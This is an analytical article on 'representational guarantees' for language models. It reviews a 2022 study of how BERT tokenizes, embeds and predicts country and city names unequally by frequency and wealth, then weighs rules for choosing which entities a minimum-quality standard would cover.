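# Representational guarantees for language models: what a minimum standard for significant entities would require

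## The 2022 proposal and the study behind it

A representational guarantee is a commitment that a language model represents every significant entity at or above a stated minimum quality. An entity is a particular thing with a name, such as a country, city, people, language, organisation or person. Language models learn from large bodies of text that contain far more about some entities than about others. A guarantee would set a minimum score that the model must reach on a stated test for each covered entity.

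Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) introduced the term "representational guarantees" in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*. The three Stanford researchers had found that a widely used model handled the names of rich countries better than the names of poor ones, and they asked what it could look like to impose "a minimum quality of representation for significant entities". They closed the paper by asking how to make sure that country names have their own entries in a model's vocabulary, and how to guarantee a minimum distinctness and the recognition of historically disadvantaged groups. They expected such guarantees to be difficult to design and to need expertise from several fields, and they left the work to others. The paper contains no rule for deciding which entities are significant, no minimum score and no procedure for checking one.

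The 2022 paper offers three criteria of quality. A model meets the criterion of consistency if it splits all names of one type into the same number of pieces. It meets distinctiveness if entities of one type are equally easy to tell apart in the model's internal representation. It meets recognizability if it can produce each entity's name where that name is the right answer. The first two criteria describe equality, not a minimum. A model that broke every country name into three pieces would be perfectly consistent, and a model that confused all countries with one another to the same degree would score perfectly on distinctiveness. This leaves a gap between the measurements and the proposed guarantee, which anyone designing a minimum standard has to fill.

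### Tokens, embeddings and masked words

Language models read and write tokens, which are units of text that may be whole words or pieces of words. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook that one of the 2022 authors co-wrote, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain that no list of whole words can be complete, because the number of different words in a body of text keeps growing as the text gets longer. Much of that growth comes from names and technical terms. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, therefore uses a fixed vocabulary of both words and fragments. One standard method of building this vocabulary starts from single characters, finds the two neighbours that most often occur together in a sample of text, joins them into a new token, and repeats the step tens of thousands of times. Common words become single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces.

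The study mainly concerned BERT, a model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, and the version studied has 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It was trained on 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021), a forerunner of the 2022 paper, reports that a word had to appear roughly 10,000 times in that text to get its own token.

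BERT turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in this version). Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, so an embedding captures some of a word's meaning. The rest of the sentence also affects the numbers, so BERT computes a new embedding each time a word occurs, and researchers who want to characterise a name have to look at it in several sentences.

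The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity. Jurafsky and Martin define it as the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their lengths:

cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and take v = (3, 4) and w = (4, 3). The dot product multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, which gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, the square root of 9 + 16. Dividing the dot product by the product of the lengths gives a cosine of 24 / 25, or 0.96, so the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. If w is (4, −3) instead, the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are perpendicular. The scale runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 to −1 (opposite directions). For two country names, a higher cosine means that the model's embeddings separate them less.

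Devlin and colleagues trained BERT by masked-word prediction. They picked 15% of the token positions in each passage at random, replaced most of those tokens with a marker that works as a blank, and had the model restore the originals from the words on both sides. The same task can be used as a test, for example by blanking out a country's name in a sentence and checking whether the model restores it. Each blank holds exactly one token, a restriction that becomes important below.

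Training frequency is how often a name occurs in the text a model learned from. Zhou and colleagues estimated it from a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of books. Representational harm is harm done by how a group or thing is depicted, conflated with others or left out. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) contrasts it with allocational harm, the inequitable distribution of things such as loans or jobs, and the taxonomy in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) includes unequal visibility and erasure as forms of representational harm. The 2022 study classes it as representational harm when a model mixes up poor countries or seldom produces their names.

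### Which names have their own token

Zhou and colleagues ran the names of the 193 member states of the United Nations through BERT's tokenizer. Of the 159 single-word names, 134 had a token of their own. The tokenizer split the other 25, dividing "Andorra", for instance, into "And" and "orra". The remaining 34 names have more than one word. Since the vocabulary holds only single words, each of those names takes at least two tokens, and "Sao Tome and Principe" takes nine.

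In a regression across all 193 names, the logarithm of training frequency explained 38% of the variance in the number of tokens. A name ten times as frequent had about 1.3 fewer tokens on average, which is roughly what one would expect from the way tokenizers work. Frequency also had a correlation of 0.82 with gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces in a year, on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The authors conclude that the countries whose names have the most tokens are also those with the lowest GDP.

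At the far end that is right. The 12 countries whose names take four or more tokens had an average GDP of about $15 billion in 2019, against $431 billion for the 134 with a single token. But the highest average, $871 billion, belongs to the 32 countries with two-token names, because "United States" is one of them. The United States produced about $21 trillion in 2019, roughly three quarters of that group's total. Take it out and the average of the other 31 falls to around $210 billion, half the one-token figure, so the authors' general picture survives. What does not survive so well is the token count as a sign of neglect. The United States fails the consistency criterion alongside Andorra, for the plain reason that its name has two words, and no one would call it poorly represented. (Abbreviations such as "US" and "UK" do have their own tokens. The authors left them out of the study, which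 if anything made the advantage of rich countries look smaller.)

The results for city names are starker and less affected by this confusion, because the study included only single-word names of cities with more than 100,000 people. Half of the 49 such cities in North America and a quarter of the 372 in Europe had their own token, compared with 5% in Africa, 4% in Asia and 7% in Central and South America. The vocabulary contained 53 of 64 British cities but only one of 89 Nigerian cities, Lagos, although Nigeria has the fourth-largest English-speaking population in the world.

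Splitting a name changes the geometry, but whether it makes a country more or less distinct depends on how the model's user combines the pieces into one embedding. A common method is to average the embeddings of the pieces. The more pieces there are, the shorter the averaged embedding, in the sense of length used above (correlation −0.92). Split country names also look more alike than whole ones under this method, with an average similarity of 0.668 against 0.628. Another common method uses only the first piece, and the result reverses, with 0.589 for split names and 0.625 for whole ones. The paper suggests giving every country a dedicated token, which would remove this source of difference but not the imbalance in the training text.

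### How well the model tells countries apart

Zhou and colleagues measured distinctiveness using only the 134 names with a token of their own. Drawing on research that has found reporters often treat Africa as one homogeneous place, they asked whether embeddings similarly blur poor countries together. They computed an embedding for each name from BERT's last four layers, sorted the names into tenths by frequency, and averaged the cosine similarity of all pairs within each tenth. The rarest tenth averaged 0.610 and the most frequent 0.582. A test that randomly reshuffled the names showed that this difference of 0.028 was unlikely to be due to chance.

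They then compared each country with all the others. France had a similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59. The researchers point out that a system that applies one similarity cut-off to every name, for instance in document search or in scoring machine translations, would treat the two countries very differently.

The contrast is striking but somewhat misleading. Most countries' average similarity to the rest lies between about 0.58 and 0.68, just below the cut-off of 0.7, so a small shift in the average moves many pairs across the cut-off. The count also depends on the set-up. In their 2021 paper, Zhou and colleagues applied the same cut-off to BERT embeddings and found 12 countries similar to France, in a comparison that included all country names and used the first token of names split into several. A minimum standard that limited how many others a country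 may resemble would be unstable for the same reasons.

Across all the countries, frequency explained 8% of the variance in average similarity. The relation is statistically solid but weak. By the fitted slope, a name a hundred times as frequent as another would have an average similarity only 0.028 lower. GDP also explained about 8% of the variance, with a correlation of −0.28.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether the weak relation came from the sentences rather than the names, since Wikipedia writes about France and Haiti in different ways. They put every name into the same 20 invented sentences, such as "I live in" followed by the country. Frequency then explained 9% of the variance, so the test sentences alone do not account for the relation, although its slope fell by more than half. The measure itself could still be at fault, because cosine similarity varies with word frequency, as they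 had reported in 2021.

A more basic problem with the criterion is that some countries really are alike, and a good representation of the world should put Norway closer to Sweden than to Peru. Equal distinctiveness therefore isn't obviously the right target, and the study gives no threshold for when two countries are too similar.

### How often the model produces the right name

The recognizability test has the clearest results of the three. For each of the 134 countries, Zhou and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia sentences that mention it, blanked out the name, and counted how often BERT's first choice was the missing country. They meant this to stand in for the many tasks that require a system to produce a country's name, such as answering a question or writing a summary. The test is hard because a sentence may offer few clues and several countries may fit. The table shows the accuracy for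 each quarter of the countries, from lowest to highest GDP, for BERT and for the models Zhou and colleagues used in looking for remedies.

| Countries by GDP | BERT | Multilingual BERT | RoBERTa | BERT after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 26% | 15% | 14% | 28% |
| Second quarter | 26% | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| Third quarter | 32% | 22% | 26% | 30% |
| Highest quarter | 42% | 29% | 39% | 38% |

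BERT restored the name in 42% of cases for the highest quarter and 26% for the lowest. The ten countries it guessed most often made up 25% of all its country guesses and the ten it guessed least often made up 2%, whereas an even spread would give any ten countries about 7.5%. BERT completed a sentence about the poorest country in the world with China, India and Brazil.

The paper's text and captions describe these figures differently. The text gives 42% and 26% as the accuracies for high-frequency and low-frequency countries, but the table's caption describes a division by GDP. The text also reports a correlation of 0.64 between how often BERT predicts a country and the country's frequency, while the chart's caption and axis label name GDP. The mismatch remains in the published version. Frequency and GDP are so closely correlated that the results would probably be similar under either reading.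 But the paper's argument links frequency to poor representation first, and only then, through a correlation, to wealth, so the difference matters, and it is unclear here which of the two the authors measured.

A second example in the paper is also flawed. The paper faults BERT for not completing a sentence about the country producing the most cocoa with "Ghana", but the largest producer is Côte d'Ivoire, with Ghana second. BERT could not have answered "Côte d'Ivoire" however much it had learned about cocoa, because the name has more than one word and the test provides only a single blank. The same is true of 59 of the 193 countries, so neither this test nor the distinctiveness test covers them. For a guarantee, this is arguably the worst result in the study, since a minimum standard would have to cover precisely those names and the test can't score them.

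Part of the 16-point gap reflects sensible behaviour rather than a failure to learn about poor countries. In ordinary text, the name behind a blank is much more likely to be "France" than "Comoros", and a model that has learned this will favour frequent names when the sentence gives little away. This habit raises accuracy on text that mentions countries in their natural proportions. But the test gave each country 100 sentences regardless of how often people write about it, so the same habit greatly lowers accuracy on rare names. Whether it is acceptable to gain accuracy on average while losing it on particular countries depends on what each entity is entitled to, which a guarantee is supposed to settle.

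### Two attempted remedies

Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of closing the gap. The first was more training text, which they tested by running the same task on two existing models. Multilingual BERT learned from Wikipedia in 104 further languages. Its accuracy was 15% for the lowest quarter of countries and 29% for the highest. RoBERTa, a later model of BERT's type with over 160 gigabytes more training text, scored 14% and 39%, a wider gap than BERT's own. They conclude that additional data does not repair the harm, most likely because it repeats the old imbalances. For example, the largest Wikipedias in multilingual BERT's training text, after English, were German, French and Polish.

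That conclusion seems right for indiscriminate additions of text, but neither model had more text about poor countries in particular. Multilingual BERT also differs from BERT in more than the quantity of text, since it has to spread its vocabulary and parameters over a hundred languages, and it did worse for countries in every quarter. The comparison is weak evidence of what a deliberately balanced corpus would do.

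The second remedy came closer to that. The authors picked 20 countries at random, collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences mentioning each, and continued BERT's training on those sentences for four passes. Accuracy rose from 31.75% to 44.55% on the 20 countries but fell from 31.56% to 28.89% on all the others. They describe the method as promising, with trade-offs, and note that it requires someone to know about the inequality beforehand and have enough text to correct it.

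This is the only experiment in the paper that changes frequency instead of observing it, so it is the best evidence that frequency matters. A model given more sentences about a country produces that country's name more readily. The correlation between a country's GDP and how often the model predicted it also dropped from 0.64 to 0.22.

The gain looks less impressive as evidence of better knowledge, because much of what the model learned was to name the 20 countries more often, whether or not the sentence called for them. These countries are about 15% of the 134, and they were the right answer in about 15% of the test sentences. They received 17.6% of the model's country guesses before the extra training and 44.4% afterwards. Their share of guesses rose by a factor of 2.5, but the number of correct answers for them rose by a factor of only 1.4. Unless the retrained model filled the blanks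 with country names less often than before, a guess that named one of the 20 was right only a little more than half as often as it had been.

Overall accuracy did not improve either. Weighted by group size, the average was 31.6% before the extra training and 31.2% after, because a gain in the group of 20 countries was offset by a loss in the group of 114. Accuracy rose by two points in the lowest quarter and fell by four in the highest, so most of the narrowing between them came from the decline in the highest quarter.

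The choice of countries also limits what can be learned from the experiment. The 20 were selected at random, including India, Iran and Poland along with Chad and Barbados, and before treatment they scored almost exactly the same as the rest. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can raise the scores of chosen countries, but not how hard it would be to raise the weakest ones to a given level, as enforcing a minimum would require. The paper reports averages for groups of countries, and a group averaging 26% can include a country at 5%.

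### From rare names to poor countries to harm

Zhou and colleagues base their case for guarantees on four claims: rare names get worse representations, rare names tend to belong to poor countries, worse representation of poor countries is a harm, and a minimum standard would prevent it. The first claim is well supported for token counts and masked-word prediction, but poorly supported for distinctiveness.

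The second holds on average, with large exceptions. Among the 20 countries chosen for extra training, Syria's name occurs about 54,000 times in the estimated training text and Qatar's about 23,000 times, although Qatar's GDP was nine times Syria's. War, like wealth, makes a country appear more often in the text. A developer choosing the rarest names and one choosing the poorest countries would therefore pick overlapping but different lists. Name counts also include mentions of things other than the country. "Guinea" appears in the data as often as "Syria", no doubt partly because of New Guinea, and "Chad" is also a man's first name. Zhou and colleagues filtered out both names for this reason in their 2021 work, along with "Jordan", "Mali" and "Georgia", but in 2022 Guinea and Chad were among the 20 countries that received extra training.

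The third link is a moral claim, which the measurements can't establish alone. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* classes a gap in accuracy between groups as a matter of capability fairness, which covers differences in performance on any task and makes no assumption about harm outside the test, though such differences are expected to contribute to harm later. Zhou and colleagues go further and treat low recognition as a representational harm in itself, with erasure as the extreme case. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) defines erasure as a systematic failure to recognise or represent the existence of specific groups. A country that BERT names correctly a quarter of the time does not clearly meet that definition, though the 59 countries whose names cannot fit into the blank come closer. Unequal performance and erasure can occur together. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) observes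 that systems which work less well for some groups often also erase them by denying the legitimacy of the group or its language, and gives the example of a system that serves speakers of African American Language worse than speakers of mainstream American English. This argument applies to countries only if people are affected in a comparable way, and the 2022 study did not examine the model's users.

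The study gives a reason to want a minimum standard and some warning of the drawbacks one might have, but only its retraining experiment provides evidence on whether a developer could meet one. All of this evidence comes from small models that fill in blanks, which chatbots that write whole answers have since overtaken. The unevenness has persisted, however. In *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), eight models questioned in English about official statistics averaged 49–50% accuracy for the United States and the United Kingdom and 20% for Nigeria.

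## Choosing which entities the guarantee covers

A guarantee has to specify which entities it covers, and there are millions of candidates. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, Heinzerling and Inui (2020) trained models to memorise facts about the roughly 6 million entities with an article in the English Wikipedia, whereas earlier researchers had kept to the roughly 21,000 whose names fit into a single token. Some selection is necessary, partly because adding entities can lower how well a model learns each one. The choice depends largely on what "significant" means. An entity can matter to the world at large or matter a great deal to the people who live in it, belong to it or speak it, and the possible selection rules differ mainly in which kind of importance they measure.

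### Official lists and size thresholds

The simplest option is to use a list that someone else maintains, as Zhou and colleagues did with the member states of the United Nations. The UN list is short and public, and a developer can't quietly drop a country on which its model scores badly. It also gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same standing as India. That seems right if the guarantee is meant to respect each country rather than to serve the most users.

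Existing members of the United Nations decide which states may join, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block an application. Taiwan and Kosovo are missing from the membership list because of disputes over their status, which have no bearing on whether people need accurate information about them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a broader list, the two-letter country codes that appear at the end of many web addresses. Its 249 entries include dependent territories such as Greenland. It labels Taiwan a province of China and omits Kosovo, so European Union bodies use a makeshift code for Kosovo. Neither list covers cities or peoples, though a separate ISO standard has codes for more than 7,000 languages.

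Zhou and colleagues set a threshold of 100,000 people for cities, which produced 2,873 single-word names. Of these, 85% belong to cities in Africa, Asia, and Central and South America, the regions whose city names are mostly missing from BERT's vocabulary. The advantage of a population threshold is that it selects cities by how many people live there, whether or not anyone writes about them in English.

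Thresholds also have practical drawbacks. A city's population depends on the boundary used. The study also excluded cities with multi-word names, so a guarantee would have to add back New York, São Paulo and Addis Ababa. The same threshold applied to countries would exclude Tuvalu and Monaco. It would be perverse for languages, which often need protection because they have few speakers.

### Popularity and the circularity problem

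Researchers usually separate famous entities from obscure ones using Wikipedia page views or data from Wikidata, its companion database, where volunteers record facts as short structured statements. *TailNLG* (2026), a benchmark for writing about obscure entities, acknowledges that there is no agreed cutoff. It sets its own by the number of Wikidata statements about each entity, which classes London and Google as famous and the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel as obscure.

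A popularity rule is easy to apply, covers every type of entity and roughly follows what people want to know. But it is circular, because the people who write the text that models learn from and the people who look things up on Wikipedia tend to be interested in the same things. Models represent frequently mentioned entities better, so a list of the most popular ones will consist largely of entities that already do well. A guarantee changes something only where a covered entity would otherwise fall below the floor. With a popularity list, a developer could therefore make an impressive promise that takes little work to keep and changes little.

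The best evidence on the overlap comes from OLMo, a family of models whose complete training text is public. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often the names of 2,000 entities occur in its 7.4 trillion tokens and compared the counts with page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024. The rank correlation was 0.83 for places, 0.82 for people and 0.69 for products. These figures probably exaggerate the link, because the sample for each type includes only the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned of 5,000 entities. Among the 200 least-mentioned places alone, the correlation was −0.02. Page views may still carry some information about obscure places, since a narrow range of frequencies would weaken any correlation. But the result suggests that page views, though good for separating famous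 entities from obscure ones, are a poor way to choose among the obscure ones, where the cutoff for a generous list would fall.

Asking a language model to draw up the list would make the problem worse. When Mozafari and colleagues had the larger OLMo model judge which of two entities was more popular, its rankings correlated slightly more strongly with training frequency than page views did (an average of 0.80 against 0.76). *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) likewise found an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and internal signs of familiarity in 22 models.

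Attention on Wikipedia is lopsided. The English article on the United States is the most viewed of all, with 322.8 million views according to Yasseri (2026), in *Wikipedia turns 25*. That averages about 13 million a year over the encyclopedia's 25 years, a fifth of the 61.7 million views that all 40,914 articles on rivers drew in 2024. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), who report the river figures in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, found that 81 rivers, including the Rio Grande, the Jordan and the Yangtze, took a third of those views. Those 81 averaged about 254,000 views each, and the rest about 1,000.

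Braslavski and colleagues then had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, write about 1,000 of the rivers, and compared its statements with Wikipedia. They found support for 74% of its statements about the most-viewed group, 63% for a middle group and 50% for the least-viewed. A list of the top 81 would thus protect the rivers that GPT-5 already described best. A rule based on Wikidata can have the same effect. In a random sample used by *Beyond Questions* (2026), only 5% of entities had 50 or more statements. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, was right in 48% of what it stated about that group, against 37% for entities with fewer than 20 statements. (Llama 4 Scout, from Meta, showed no such pattern, but it produced only about 9% of the known facts for any group.)

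The 20 countries that Zhou and colleagues picked for extra training show how the circularity could affect people. A list of every country whose name occurs at least 25,000 times in BERT's estimated training text would include Iceland, with 31,763 mentions and fewer than 400,000 inhabitants, but exclude Myanmar, with 23,840 mentions and more than 50 million inhabitants. It would also exclude Angola and Uzbekistan. Dividing mentions by population would not solve the problem, because India would then rank as the most neglected of the 20, although its name occurs more than twice as often as any other.

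An error about a popular entity does mislead more people, so a developer that can fix its model's errors about only one river should presumably choose the Yangtze over the Pequonnock in Connecticut. But this doesn't justify limiting the guarantee to a short list of popular entities. Suppose people asked GPT-5 about rivers in proportion to page views, and each answer contained the same number of statements. The top 81 rivers would receive a third of the questions but, on the accuracy figures above, account for only 23% of the unsupported statements, so most of the errors readers met would concern rivers outside the list. A guarantee is also a commitment to each covered entity, so the fact that few people ask about one of them is a weak reason for getting it wrong.

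Popularity counts have other faults besides circularity. Pew Research Center (2026) leaves the Wikipedia article on Cleopatra out of its ranking of page views because Google's voice assistant used her name as an example query, which inflated the count. Counting the languages in which an entity has an article is no more reliable. Pew also reports that an automated program has written so many articles in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, that the Cebuano edition of Wikipedia is now the second largest.

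Wikidata's coverage is also uneven. *Filling in the Blanks* (2025), a review of research on its gaps, reports that 11 languages account for half the content. According to *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026), people with nationalities from the Global South appear at 0.27 times their expected share. Czech speakers make up about 0.15% of the world's population but more than 7% of the entries recording which languages a person speaks or writes. A small, active group of editors can evidently produce this kind of overrepresentation, and a rule based on links would favor the overrepresented group.

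Different counts also produce different lists. In the database used by *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), at least 15 facts point to ESPN, the American sports broadcaster, but ESPN turned up only once in 200,000 Wikipedia articles, a count so low that the name-matching may be at fault. Braslavski and colleagues also found large disagreements between languages. English and Chinese page views had a correlation of 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for natural disasters. Any single threshold would also favour some types of entity over others, since the average article on a car model had about 30 times as many views as the average article on a river.

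### Editorial lists, user need and nomination

People can also choose the entities one at a time. Volunteer editors of English Wikipedia, for example, keep a list of "vital articles" on the subjects they consider most important for that edition, arranged in five nested levels. The largest level has room for 50,000 articles and held 49,911 in 2024. Editors debate additions and removals, so an important subject that few people look up could be included, which would not happen under a page-view rule. However, the criteria favour broad subjects, and many entries are ideas or fields of study rather than named things. The list is also tailored to English Wikipedia, where editors use it to decide which articles to improve.

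A related list, of the articles every Wikipedia should have, is meant for all languages and would be a better starting point for a worldwide guarantee. But it has only about 1,000 entries to cover all of human knowledge, so few cities or peoples can be on it. Lists chosen by editors also reflect what those editors pay attention to. WikiProject Vital Articles, the Wikipedia group that maintains the English list, warns volunteers that American-European bias is the bias they will meet most often. The warning is about how people write and illustrate the articles, but there is little reason to think that the same people choose subjects without that bias.

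User need would be a better guide than fame if anyone could measure it well. A developer's logs record what people ask, and a rule could give more weight to questions where a mistake could do more harm, so that a district hospital ranked above a film star. But the logs only cover people who already use the system. Someone in Kano who got poor answers about the city may have stopped asking, and the developer would then mistake the effect of poor representation for lack of interest. Outsiders can't normally inspect the logs, so the rule would also be hard to verify.

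Nomination by the communities concerned is the one method that doesn't depend on existing attention. A Yorùbá organisation knows which towns, titles and historical figures matter to Yorùbá speakers, and how to spell them. But nomination favours communities with the time and organisation to apply, and two groups may both claim to speak for the same people. Outside help can reduce the first problem. The 2026 evaluation of Wikidata's coverage of people recommends campaigns for Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, modelled on AfroCROWD and Women in Red, two volunteer programmes that add missing subjects to Wikipedia and its sister projects. According to the evaluation, such programmes can measurably change the gaps in coverage, especially when they are sustained.

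### Four rules applied to twelve entities

The table illustrates how two official lists and two numerical thresholds apply to a dozen cases. Four of the entities are invented: a Lagos district of 150,000 people with a little-read article, a language with 5,000 speakers, a regional company, and a private individual. The population rule counts the people who live in a place, belong to a people or speak a language, so it does not apply to companies. The page-view entries for real entities are estimates, but none is close to the threshold.

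| Entity | UN member | ISO country code | At least 100,000 people | At least 100,000 English page views a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chad | in | in | in | in |
| Tuvalu | in | in | out | in |
| Taiwan | out | in | in | in |
| Kosovo | out | out | in | in |
| Greenland | out | in | out | in |
| Lagos | out | out | in | in |
| Lagos district | out | out | in | out |
| Yorùbá people | out | out | in | in |
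| Small language | out | out | out | out |
| ESPN | out | out | out | in |
| Regional company | out | out | out | out |
| Private individual | out | out | out | out |

Only Chad passes every test. The page-view rule looks the most generous, covering eight entities, because most of the real places and peoples here are well known by an encyclopedia's standards. Its bias shows among the less famous entities, where it includes an American broadcaster but excludes a district with 150,000 residents. The population rule includes the district and excludes the broadcaster, but it also excludes Tuvalu and Greenland. Combining the ISO codes with the population threshold would cover all eight places and peoples. Only the small language would still lack a protection it arguably should have, which the separate ISO list of languages or a nomination could provide.

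### Disputed, nested and changing entities

Putting a disputed territory on the list means the model must represent it adequately, but doesn't settle what the model should say about its status. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models with questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English and reports that 15 took inconsistent stances in the two languages. That count appears to include Qwen3 Max, a Chinese model, even though it scored 0 out of 10 in both. Scoring answers about sovereignty as right or wrong requires a position on the dispute, and a guarantee that adopted such a benchmark would adopt its position too.

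A more defensible rule would cover any territory with a working administration and a settled population, and state that listing a territory implies no view on its recognition. The minimum standard could then count only facts that neither side disputes, such as the names of towns and rivers, along with the fact that a dispute exists. This won't satisfy a government that regards the listing as an insult, but leaving a territory out is also a political act, and it harms the residents more.

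Names cause a similar but less obvious problem. The UN list that Zhou and colleagues used includes Eswatini, which BERT splits into four or more tokens. The country was called Swaziland until April 2018, six months before Google published BERT, so most of the text that BERT learned from would have used the old name. A test of "Eswatini" alone measures how fast the new name spread as well as how much the model learned about the country. The guarantee's list should therefore record former names and names in other languages, with the dates of any changes.

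The list also needs an identifier for each entry, because different things share names. English Wikipedia had articles on eight Colorado Rivers in September 2025, and Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 non-unique names among rivers with an article. They found that shared names are more common among more obscure entities, so the problem is greatest for the entities that a guarantee is most likely to help.

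Peoples need their own entries, because a list of states doesn't adequately cover them. The Yorùbá, for example, number in the tens of millions and live mainly in Nigeria, Benin and Togo, but a model could do well on all three countries and know little about Yorùbá history or religion. Including the Yorùbá language by its ISO code wouldn't solve this, since many people of Yorùbá descent don't speak it. There is no official world list of peoples, so nomination is more useful for peoples than for other kinds of entity.

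Nested places raise a similar but more manageable issue. Knowing that Lagos is Nigeria's largest city counts as knowledge of both, but a good score for Nigeria may come almost entirely from facts about Lagos and the capital, Abuja. If the list covers Nigeria, Lagos and a district of Lagos, each needs questions that are specifically about it. The list also depends on how finely entities are divided, which is inconsistent in databases. Braslavski and colleagues point out that Wikidata has a separate entry for each version of the BMW 3 Series but a single one for all six generations of the Honda CR-V. Any count of views or links depends on how the database happens to divide its entries.

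Public attention can also shift after a model is trained. Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting page views at the end of 2024 because an entity may become far more popular after that, as they say of Greenland. Revising the list every few years would handle most such changes, but a war or an annexation may require a faster amendment.

### Companies and private individuals

Companies have a commercial reason to want a place on the list, and a trade has grown up around getting chatbots to mention them more often. *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (Varga, 2026), written by a practitioner in that trade, advises organisations to obtain a Wikidata identifier, use their name consistently and collect references from third parties. The advice is legitimate, but a company that paid for this work could pass a threshold based on links or statements.

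Varga's own results suggest that companies have a stronger claim to accuracy than to exposure. Varga asked two models about 50 prominent Hungarian firms, such as OTP Bank, and 50 little-known ones, then checked whether the sources they cited were real. The models fabricated 53% of their citations for the prominent firms and 38% for the others. One practitioner's study of a single country can't settle the matter, but it does show that prominence doesn't guarantee accurate citations.

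A guarantee can reasonably require a model to produce "Ghana" where Ghana is the right answer. But a regional accounting firm and each of its competitors would all claim to be the right answer to "Who is a good accountant in Szeged?" Requiring the model to name a company at some minimum rate would give that company free advertising. If a list covers companies at all, it should protect them only against false statements, with a possible exception for companies that people depend on, such as a region's only water supplier.

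Private individuals are the clearest case for exclusion. Being better known to a language model benefits a country but may endanger a person who is hiding from a former partner, or be unwelcome to someone who prefers to be left alone. In some places, data-protection law also gives people a say. A sensible default would cover only people with a public role, which would exclude someone whose page views come from a single embarrassing video. Public figures raise the circularity problem again. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* puts women at 0.57 times their expected share, so a list of notable people taken from Wikidata would start with that imbalance. Listing everyone who holds a stated office, such as every national legislator, would be fairer to officeholders but would miss artists and scientists.

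### What a list should publish

No rule discussed here is good enough alone, but some combinations are defensible. One would combine the ISO country codes, all places and peoples with populations above 100,000, the ISO list of languages, and nominations for whatever these miss. With 249 countries and territories, more than 7,000 languages and the 2,873 cities in the 2022 study, this list would have at least 10,000 entries, not counting peoples or cities with longer names. That is a fifth of the size of the largest level of Wikipedia's vital articles, so maintaining it seems manageable. Page views would not determine which entities are included, but they could help a developer decide which failures to fix first.

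Whatever the combination, outsiders can judge a list only if its keeper publishes four things. The first is the rule, in enough detail that two people applying it would produce the same list, with the source of every population figure and the reason for every threshold. The keeper should fix the rule before anyone scores a model on it, so that a developer can't try several plausible thresholds and announce the one its model passes.

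The exclusions need as much care as the entries. They include whole categories, such as private individuals, and entities that fall just short of a threshold, such as a city of 98,000. Some of the most important exclusions may be unintentional. Braslavski and colleagues dropped river articles that Wikipedia marks as incomplete, because they would have had nothing to check the models' answers against, and this alone cut the number of rivers from 40,914 to 17,783. That was reasonable for a test of accuracy, but in a guarantee the same step would remove more than half the rivers, probably including the worst represented, without anyone having judged them insignificant. The keeper should leave such entities on the list and mark them as covered but not yet testable.

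An appeal route lets people challenge an omission, an unwanted entry or a name. The published terms should state who may appeal, what evidence counts and how soon the keeper will decide, and the keeper should publish the reasons for each decision. The same procedure should apply to residents of a town left off the list and to a company's marketing department, since the rule on companies can account for the difference between the two cases.

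The last item is a revision date, with an archive of earlier versions. Kosovo's entry, for instance, might include its identifier, its names in Albanian, Serbian and English, the criterion it meets (population), a note that its listing implies no view on statehood, and the dates of the keeper's last and next reviews. Every published score should refer to a dated version of the list. Otherwise, a developer could report an improvement that came entirely from removing the entities on which its model did worst.

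## Testing how a model represents an entity's name internally

Once a list sets which entities a guarantee covers, each entity needs to be scored on a test. Two of the 2022 criteria concern the inside of a model. Consistency is about how the tokenizer divides a name, and distinctiveness is about how well the model's embeddings keep names apart. In BERT, rare names did worse on both, though only slightly on distinctiveness. Later research on larger models gives good reasons to drop consistency as a requirement and to use a better test of distinctiveness.

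### How byte-pair encoding divides names

Most current models build their vocabularies with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. Suppose the sample of text contains only three words: "iran" six times, "iraq" five times and "oman" twice. The pairs "i" and "r" and "r" and "a" each occur 11 times, so the algorithm breaks the tie by taking the first and adds "ir" to the vocabulary. It then recounts, finds "ir" followed by "a" 11 times, and adds "ira". The next two merges produce "iran" and "iraq". If the developer has set a limit of four merges, the algorithm stops there, and "oman" remains split into four letters.

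Real vocabularies grow in the same way to 100,000 tokens or more, so a name's token count depends largely on how often the name appears in the text used to build the tokenizer. Tokenizers now usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of letters. This puts some names at a further disadvantage, because letters in most other scripts take two or more bytes each, compared with one for a Latin letter. *Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which GPT-4's tokenizer needed 11.7 times as many tokens for Burmese text as for the same text in English.

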